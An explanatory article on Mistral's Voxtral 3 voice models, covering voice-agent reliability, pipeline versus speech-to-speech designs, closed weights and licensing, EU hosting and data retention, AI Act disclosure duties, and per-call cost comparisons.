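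Reading the number back raises success from 72% to 92% if callers notice every mistake and their second attempt is as reliable as the first. Confirming it in two groups of four, with one retry for each, raises success to about 96%, because a mistake in one group doesn't mean repeating the other. The real gains will be smaller, since the same accent or noise can cause the same error twice. Keypad entry avoids the transcription problem.

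Context biasing can help with names that come up during a call, such as the name of a doctor mentioned in a letter. However, when a developer changes the vocabulary list mid-call, LiveKit's plugin reconnects and discards any transcript that isn't final. The change is safest while the agent is talking, although the transcript could miss a few words if the caller interrupts at that moment.

Confirmation can also catch the language model's mistakes. The question "Shall I book Tuesday 3 November at 5:45 pm with Dr Martin, the dermatologist?" lets Béatrice correct the date and the doctor. The company's code should build this question from the same data it will use for the booking. If the language model writes the question separately, the question could contain one date and the booking another, and Béatrice's "yes" wouldn't catch the mistake.

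### Would a speech-to-speech model do better?

A speech-to-speech model receives the tone that a transcript leaves out, such as the doubt in Béatrice's voice if she says "Tuesday?" But it can still get a digit wrong and send the wrong number to a tool.

Lyzr, whose platform offers both designs, says speech-to-speech models have delays below 500 milliseconds, handle interruptions better and have more natural intonation. Its example is OpenAI's gpt-4o-realtime, which is now an old model. MaiAgent, which also offers both designs, recommends a pipeline to customers who need full tool support and flexibility and can accept slightly more delay. For companies that want their own brand's voice, it also offers a hybrid that passes a real-time model's reply through separate speech generation.

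These are product guides, so they are weak evidence about performance, but neither company has an obvious reason to favour one design over the other. The point about tools will probably be the first to go out of date, because speech-to-speech models can make tool calls too, and newer ones may do it much more reliably.

The pipeline's interchangeable parts are a more lasting advantage, since changing the reasoning in a speech-to-speech model usually means changing the voice as well. A pipeline can also log the exact text that the language model received, which makes it easier to find out whether a bad booking began with the transcript or with the model's reasoning. But if the transcriber turned "4420" into "4402", the log will show "4402", and only a recording of the call can reveal the mistake.

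How much delay is acceptable depends on how often each agent fails. Suppose a speech-to-speech agent replies 0.9 seconds faster on each turn, which saves nine seconds over a ten-turn call. If it also fails in five more calls out of every hundred, and each failure needs a five-minute call from staff, those failures add an average of 15 seconds per call, so the slower agent is the better choice. With only two extra failures per hundred calls, they would add six seconds per call, and the faster agent would be better.

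Nobody appears to have published the figures needed for this comparison for Mistral's complete pipeline. A day after the launch, Fernandez noted that no independent test covered its tool calls, and TrustList found no independent test of the release at all. In its December post, Mistral evaluates transcription, speaker labels, context biasing and end-of-turn detection, but not whether the agent finishes a caller's task.

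Artificial Analysis ranks transcription and speech generation separately, so its rankings don't fill this gap. An agent made from highly ranked parts could still book an appointment for the wrong date.

A proper test would run complete calls, with corrections, interruptions and phone-quality sound, and then check the clinic's calendar. An agent would pass a call only if it made the right booking and changed nothing else. The same calls could also test a speech-to-speech agent. If an agent passed 90 out of 100 calls, its true success rate could plausibly be between 83% and 94%, so 100 calls would be enough to distinguish it from an agent that succeeds 70% of the time, but not from one that succeeds 93% of the time.

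## Licence, hosting, data retention and price

A company can run Voxtral 3 on its own servers, but the weights aren't available for public download. Mistral supplies them privately under a contract. According to Le Recul, Mistral's announcement refers interested customers to its sales team.

Open weights and private deployment both keep the audio on the customer's machines, but they differ in what the customer may do with the model. Mistral released several earlier Voxtral models under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use a model commercially, change it, pass it on or sell access to it. Under a private contract, the customer has only the rights written into the contract.

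Mistral doesn't appear to have published a price or standard terms for self-deployment. Buyers should ask whether they may keep running the model after the contract ends, whether it works without a connection to Mistral, and whether they may train it further on their own recordings.

At the usual two bytes per parameter, Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 needs about 8 gigabytes of memory for its weights, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 needs about 238 gigabytes, which usually requires several data-centre chips. Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter would cut this to about 60 gigabytes, perhaps with some loss of accuracy.

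### Which earlier models were open

| Model | Released | Public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Voxtral Small and Voxtral Mini | July 2025 | Yes, Apache 2.0 |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe | July 2025 | No |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe 2 | February 2026 | No |
| Voxtral Realtime | February 2026 | Yes, Apache 2.0 |
| Voxtral TTS | March 2026 | Yes, for non-commercial use only |
| All four Voxtral 3 models | October 2026 | No |

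The software developer Simon Willison reported in July 2025 that the two main models had an Apache licence. In February, he noted that only one of the two new models had open weights and that Voxtral Realtime was an 8.87-gigabyte download.

The other February model, for recordings, was never open. Mistral labelled it "Premier" and sold it through its API. Mistral also said customers could deploy both February models on their own premises or in a private cloud. The seemingly odd October arrangement therefore already applied to one model in February.

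Voxtral 3 is the first Voxtral generation without any open model, as Le Recul reported. A broader claim that spread after the launch goes too far. Bartlett (2026), in *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers*, wrote that Voxtral 3 has nothing to download, "unlike every Voxtral before it", but nobody could download Voxtral Mini Transcribe 2 either.

Customers who move from Voxtral Mini Transcribe 2 to its successor lose no licensing freedom. People who want live transcription do, because Mistral has replaced an Apache-licensed model with a closed one. Hobbyists and researchers also lose some freedom in speech generation, but businesses were never allowed to use the free weights commercially.

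### The argument over closed weights

Bartlett writes for people who run AI models at home and need to download them rather than sign a sales contract. He therefore left Voxtral TTS 3 off his list of usable voices and recommended other companies' models. For transcription, he suggested IBM's Granite Speech, which covers seven languages in under a gigabyte, or Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR, which covers 30 languages in 4.7 gigabytes. For speech, he chose Qwen3-TTS, which speaks ten languages. All three have Apache licences, though IBM also offers a non-commercial version of Granite. Bartlett took the sizes from the models' download pages and had not yet measured a complete voice assistant built from them.

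These alternatives cover far fewer languages than Voxtral 3. Another model on his list, Fish Audio's Drama 3, supports 83 languages, but its full version needs 37 gigabytes. Companies with annual revenue of $500,000 or more also can't use it commercially for free.

Open weights also let other companies compete with the developer on price. OpenRouter's *Mistral*, a page on a marketplace for AI models, lists DeepInfra serving the small July 2025 Voxtral model for $0.000017 a second. That is about $0.001 a minute, less than a third of Mistral's October price for Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3. The older model isn't equivalent, since it supports far fewer languages, but it gives customers an alternative. Other companies can offer Voxtral 3 only with Mistral's agreement.

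Two months before the release, Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) made a good case for open weights, saying that they give customers "the ability to see inside a model, adapt it" and keep what they build with it. A contract could grant the same abilities, but the customer would have to negotiate for them.

Mistral doesn't appear to have answered the critics directly. It generally argues that customers need control over where a model runs, and it says most of them already run its models in their own data centres and cloud environments. For a bank with lawyers and a purchasing department, a private deployment may be nearly as good as a download, and it may come with support. A small clinic or university lab has little bargaining power.

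The text normaliser that Mistral published helps outsiders to repeat its scoring, but it doesn't let them inspect or change the speech models.

Mistral Small 4, the language model in the middle of the pipeline, is still open. Mistral lists it under Apache 2.0, so a developer could run it privately alongside open speech models from other companies. Mistral hasn't released the version it trained for Voxtral Small Transcribe 3.

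### What happens to the older models

On 31 October 2026, Mistral deprecated Voxtral TTS, the speech generator it released in March, and it tells developers to use Voxtral TTS 3 for new work. A deprecated model keeps working until a later retirement date, when requests to it fail and products that still use it can break.

According to ChangeRadar's *Mistral*, a page that tracks changes to AI services, Mistral deprecated its language model Mistral Small 3.2 on 30 April 2026 and set its retirement for 31 July, three months later. Mistral Small 3.1 had only 24 days' notice, from 6 to 30 November 2025. Customers of the older Voxtral models may also get less than three months' notice, so it is worth checking those models' retirement dates now.

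Mistral says its lifecycle policy covers models on its hosted API, so the policy doesn't disable copies on people's own computers. The March weights have a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-NC 4.0, which Mistral can't withdraw from people who follow its terms. A researcher who downloaded the weights can keep using, sharing and adapting them for non-commercial purposes, with credit to Mistral. But Mistral may never fix their faults, and the public version has only the preset voices.

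A business that used the March voice through Mistral's service can't avoid the deprecation by downloading the weights, because answering customers is a commercial use. It has to move to Voxtral TTS 3, arrange a separate licence or choose another supplier.

### Where Mistral processes the audio

Mistral advertises an "EU-hosted API". A clinic might take this to promise three protections that each depend on something different: that patients' calls stay in Europe, that Mistral deletes them afterwards and that no foreign government can demand them.

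The location depends on the address to which the clinic's software sends its requests. Mistral's *Regional inference*, a documentation page, lists three:

- `api.mistral.ai`, the default, for which Mistral promises no particular location
- `api.eu.mistral.ai`, which uses data centres in the EU and the EFTA countries
- `api.us.mistral.ai`, which uses data centres in the United States

Mistral does not promise European processing to developers who copy a standard example without changing the API address. The European address covers the EFTA countries (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland) as well as the EU. This is no problem for most customers, but a contract that says "within the European Union" may need different wording.

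Le Recul and Fernandez report that Voxtral 3 is available through European, American and global endpoints. Cornelißen advises developers who plan to rely on the European endpoint to request its list of models first, which takes a few lines of code.

It is less clear whether Mistral's regional hosting covers the voice agent. Mistral's regional page excludes "Agents" and other features that store data between requests. Function calling is the only language model tool that works regionally, and a workload that depends on an unsupported feature loses the regional guarantee. A clinic's `get_referral` function should qualify, but web search, document libraries and connectors would not.

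Mistral wrote that page before it released Voxtral 3, so it is unclear from the page whether the new voice agent service counts as one of the excluded agents. A clinic should get a written answer from Mistral. If the service is excluded, the clinic could still call the live transcriber, language model and voice separately through the European address, provided all three are available there.

Account settings, API keys, billing records and usage statistics may still go through systems outside the chosen region. Mistral also says in its August post that it may make limited transfers outside the region to sub-processors, the outside companies that help run the service. It lists safeguards in its Trust Center, a page for security and compliance documents.

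### How long Mistral keeps it

By default, Mistral keeps API inputs and outputs for 30 days to check for abuse. Cornelißen found this period in Mistral's privacy policy, and ConductAtlas' *Data Retention*, an outside summary of the policy, gives the same figure. If a clinic handles 200 calls a day, Mistral could hold 6,000 of its calls at any time, even if all of them were processed in Europe.

ConductAtlas adds that Mistral keeps data from its Agents API until the customer closes the account. It is unclear whether this covers voice agents. If it does, data could be kept for several years rather than 30 days, so it is worth asking about before taking calls from patients.

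Mistral also offers zero data retention, which means it keeps inputs and outputs only for as long as it takes to produce a response. A customer has to request this and give a reason, and Mistral can refuse. Customers can check their privacy settings to see whether it has been approved.

Customers with zero data retention don't get it for any of the four Voxtral 3 models while those models are in Public Preview, as all four were at release. Mistral's *Zero data retention* excludes preview models, though it lists both speech generation and transcription among the endpoints it covers. Based on that list, Cornelißen told readers that transcription was included.

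An existing customer, such as a law firm, might have an approved zero-retention arrangement for Voxtral Mini Transcribe 2, which Mistral has deprecated. If the firm switches to the recommended replacement while that is still in preview, its recordings lose the protection. It could instead stay on the old model until it is retired and hope that the replacement leaves preview before then.

Removing the preview label would not by itself give a complete voice agent zero data retention, because zero retention doesn't apply to agents, stored conversations, document libraries or traces. Traces are detailed logs that developers can send to Mistral to find faults, and an administrator can switch them off.

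Mistral says in its announcement that Voxtral 3 lets organisations control whether Mistral retains their conversations. For now, that seems true only if they deploy it themselves. Even then, copies may remain in the clinic's own logs, phone system and backups, and the clinic has to set the retention limits for those itself.

Opting out of model training is a separate setting and does not stop Mistral from storing a customer's calls for 30 days.

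### Whose law reaches the provider

Le Recul notes that American competitors can't make quite the same European argument as Mistral. The main reason is the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities demand data that a provider under US jurisdiction controls, even if the provider stores it in a European data centre.

Mistral is a French company, so French and EU law apply to it directly. This is an advantage for customers worried about US authorities demanding their data, but it doesn't protect them completely. Mistral also operates an endpoint in the United States, and its sub-processors may be subject to other governments' demands. A lawyer would need to assess how far US law reaches a European company with American operations. French authorities can also make lawful demands for data.

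The route the audio takes also matters, because the agent SDK uses software from LiveKit, an American company. LiveKit may never hold callers' audio if Mistral runs the software on its own machines, but it will carry the audio if Mistral uses LiveKit's cloud service. A clinic should ask which arrangement applies, and ask its telephone provider where calls travel before they reach Mistral.

The clinic still has its own legal duties under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, wherever the servers are. For recorded meetings, Cornelißen recommends getting every participant's consent and checking the data processing agreement with the organisation's data protection officer. Mistral includes such an agreement in its terms. For patients' calls, the clinic would also need to meet the stricter rules for health data.

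### Telling callers and marking the voice

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act adds two duties for voice agents, both of which began to apply on 2 August 2026. The provider of a system that deals directly with people must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The provider of a system that generates synthetic audio must mark the output so that software can detect that it is artificial.

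The July 2026 amendment to the Act did not change the deadline for telling people. It extended the marking deadline to 2 December 2026, but only for systems on the market before 2 August. Voxtral TTS 3 came out in October, so the extension does not apply to it.

Callers must learn by the first interaction that they are talking to AI, so the safest place for the announcement is the agent's opening sentence. Mistral's staged call with Béatrice doesn't include an announcement, though the company may have left it out to save time. The announcement is more important when the voice sounds natural, because callers are less likely to realise on their own that they are talking to AI.

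A clinic can't assume that Mistral has dealt with this. Under the Act, an organisation that has a system built and puts it into service under its own name can be the system's provider. A clinic that builds "the Clinique du Parc assistant" with Mistral's kit may well be its provider, even though Mistral made the models.

Marking audio as AI-generated is mostly a technical job for whoever generates it. A metadata label would be lost on the way to a telephone, and the live connection to Voxtral TTS 3 returns raw audio, which has no place for a label. Only a watermark in the sound itself could survive a call, and Mistral's voice documentation doesn't mention one. A spoken announcement tells the caller that the voice is AI-generated, but software can't reliably use it to detect a clip cut from the middle of the call.

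People who use AI to make deepfakes, meaning convincing imitations of real people, places or events, also have to disclose it. That could include a company that uses a cloned voice, even with the speaker's consent.

### What Voxtral 3 costs

All prices are Mistral's list prices in US dollars, before tax. "Previous generation" means the February transcription models and the March speech generator.

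| Service | Previous generation | Voxtral 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings, Mini | $0.003 a minute | $0.0035 a minute in October, $0.003 in the December post |
| Recordings, Small | Not offered | $0.004 a minute |
| Live transcription | $0.006 a minute | $0.008 a minute |
| Speech generation | $16 per million characters | $13 per million characters |
| Voice agent with Mistral Small 4 | Not offered | $0.04 a minute |
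| Voice agent with a larger model | Not offered | $0.08 a minute |

Live transcription costs a third more than before, while speech generation costs about a fifth less. For an agent that speaks for half of each call, the two changes nearly cancel out.

Mistral priced Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 at $0.0035 per minute at launch, but its December post gave $0.003 without mentioning a price cut. The previous model cost $0.003, so the lower figure could be a reduction, a rounded number or a mistake. The difference is $500 per million minutes. A customer should budget for the higher price and check the first invoice.

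Transcribing an hour-long meeting costs 21 cents with Mini at the October price and 24 cents with Small. The extra three cents is little to pay if Small transcribes even one more important name correctly, so most customers should choose between them on accuracy and speed.

Mistral also offers a 50% discount on batch jobs, which run when it has capacity instead of straight away. A company with a large archive should check whether the discount covers transcription. Zero data retention excludes batch files.

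### A ten-minute call

At the basic agent rate, a ten-minute call costs 10 × $0.04 = $0.40. To compare this with separately priced parts, suppose that:

- the live model transcribes the whole ten minutes
- the agent speaks for five minutes at 150 words a minute, with six characters per word including the space, which makes 4,500 characters
- the language model replies 20 times, reading an average of 3,000 tokens each time and writing 1,500 in total

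In June, Mistral charged $0.10 per million tokens that Mistral Small 4 reads and $0.30 per million that it writes. With those prices, the call costs:

| Part | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Live transcription | 10 × $0.008 | $0.080 |
| Speech generation | 4,500 × $13 / 1,000,000 | $0.059 |
| Language model | (60,000 × $0.10 + 1,500 × $0.30) / 1,000,000 | $0.006 |
| Total | | $0.145 |

The parts cost about 14 or 15 cents, a little over a third of the agent price. Even if the agent talked for all ten minutes, the total would be only about 20 cents.

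The remaining 25 cents or so pays for Mistral to connect the parts and run the conversation. At 1,000 such calls a month, a developer who built the agent from parts would save about $255 before paying for servers, which wouldn't cover much of a developer's time. At 100,000 calls a month, the saving would be about $25,500, and building in-house starts to make sense.

The home-made agent's cost advantage still depends on its reliability. If a failed call takes five minutes of a $30-an-hour employee's time, each failure costs $2.50. The advantage would disappear if the home-made agent failed in about ten more calls per hundred than Mistral's.

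Fernandez reaches a similar result for shorter calls. He estimates that transcription and speech for 1,000 four-minute calls would cost $51.50, compared with $160 at Mistral's agent rate. The $51.50 excludes the language model, telephone service and servers. He also argues that API charges are usually not the largest cost of a pilot, and at this scale he is surely right, because planning the dialogue, connecting business software and testing noisy calls take more work.

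The larger managed agent costs $0.80 for the same ten minutes, and Le Recul points out that Mistral doesn't name the model behind it. In a price list from before Voxtral 3, Mistral charged $0.50 and $1.50 per million tokens for Mistral Large 3. At those prices, using Mistral Large 3 in the home-made agent would add less than three cents to the call, while choosing the larger managed agent adds 40 cents. The unnamed model may cost more to run, but a developer who needs stronger reasoning has reason to compare the cost of both options.

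### A rival's price and the phone bill

ElevenLabs lists its pipeline agents at $0.08 a minute, according to Le Recul. Its speech-to-speech agents cost the same plus a charge for the language model. Mistral's basic agent costs half as much as ElevenLabs' pipeline agents, and its larger agent costs the same. A fair comparison would use language models of similar ability and account for what each price includes.

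ElevenLabs released two speech-to-speech models on the same day as Voxtral 3. Cornelißen reports that the company claims the larger one replies after 0.57 seconds, and says that ElevenLabs charges for it by the minute and by the token. Ten-minute calls on such a model can vary in price because a talkative caller or long instructions can use more tokens.

Mistral's prices don't include a phone number or call charges. If the phone provider charged one cent a minute, a ten-minute call would cost 50 cents with Mistral's basic agent, or about 25 cents with the home-made one. Mistral charges 10% extra for language-model tokens on its European endpoint, but doesn't specify in its documentation whether the surcharge also applies to audio minutes or voice agents. If it did apply to the basic agent, the same call would cost 44 cents before phone charges.
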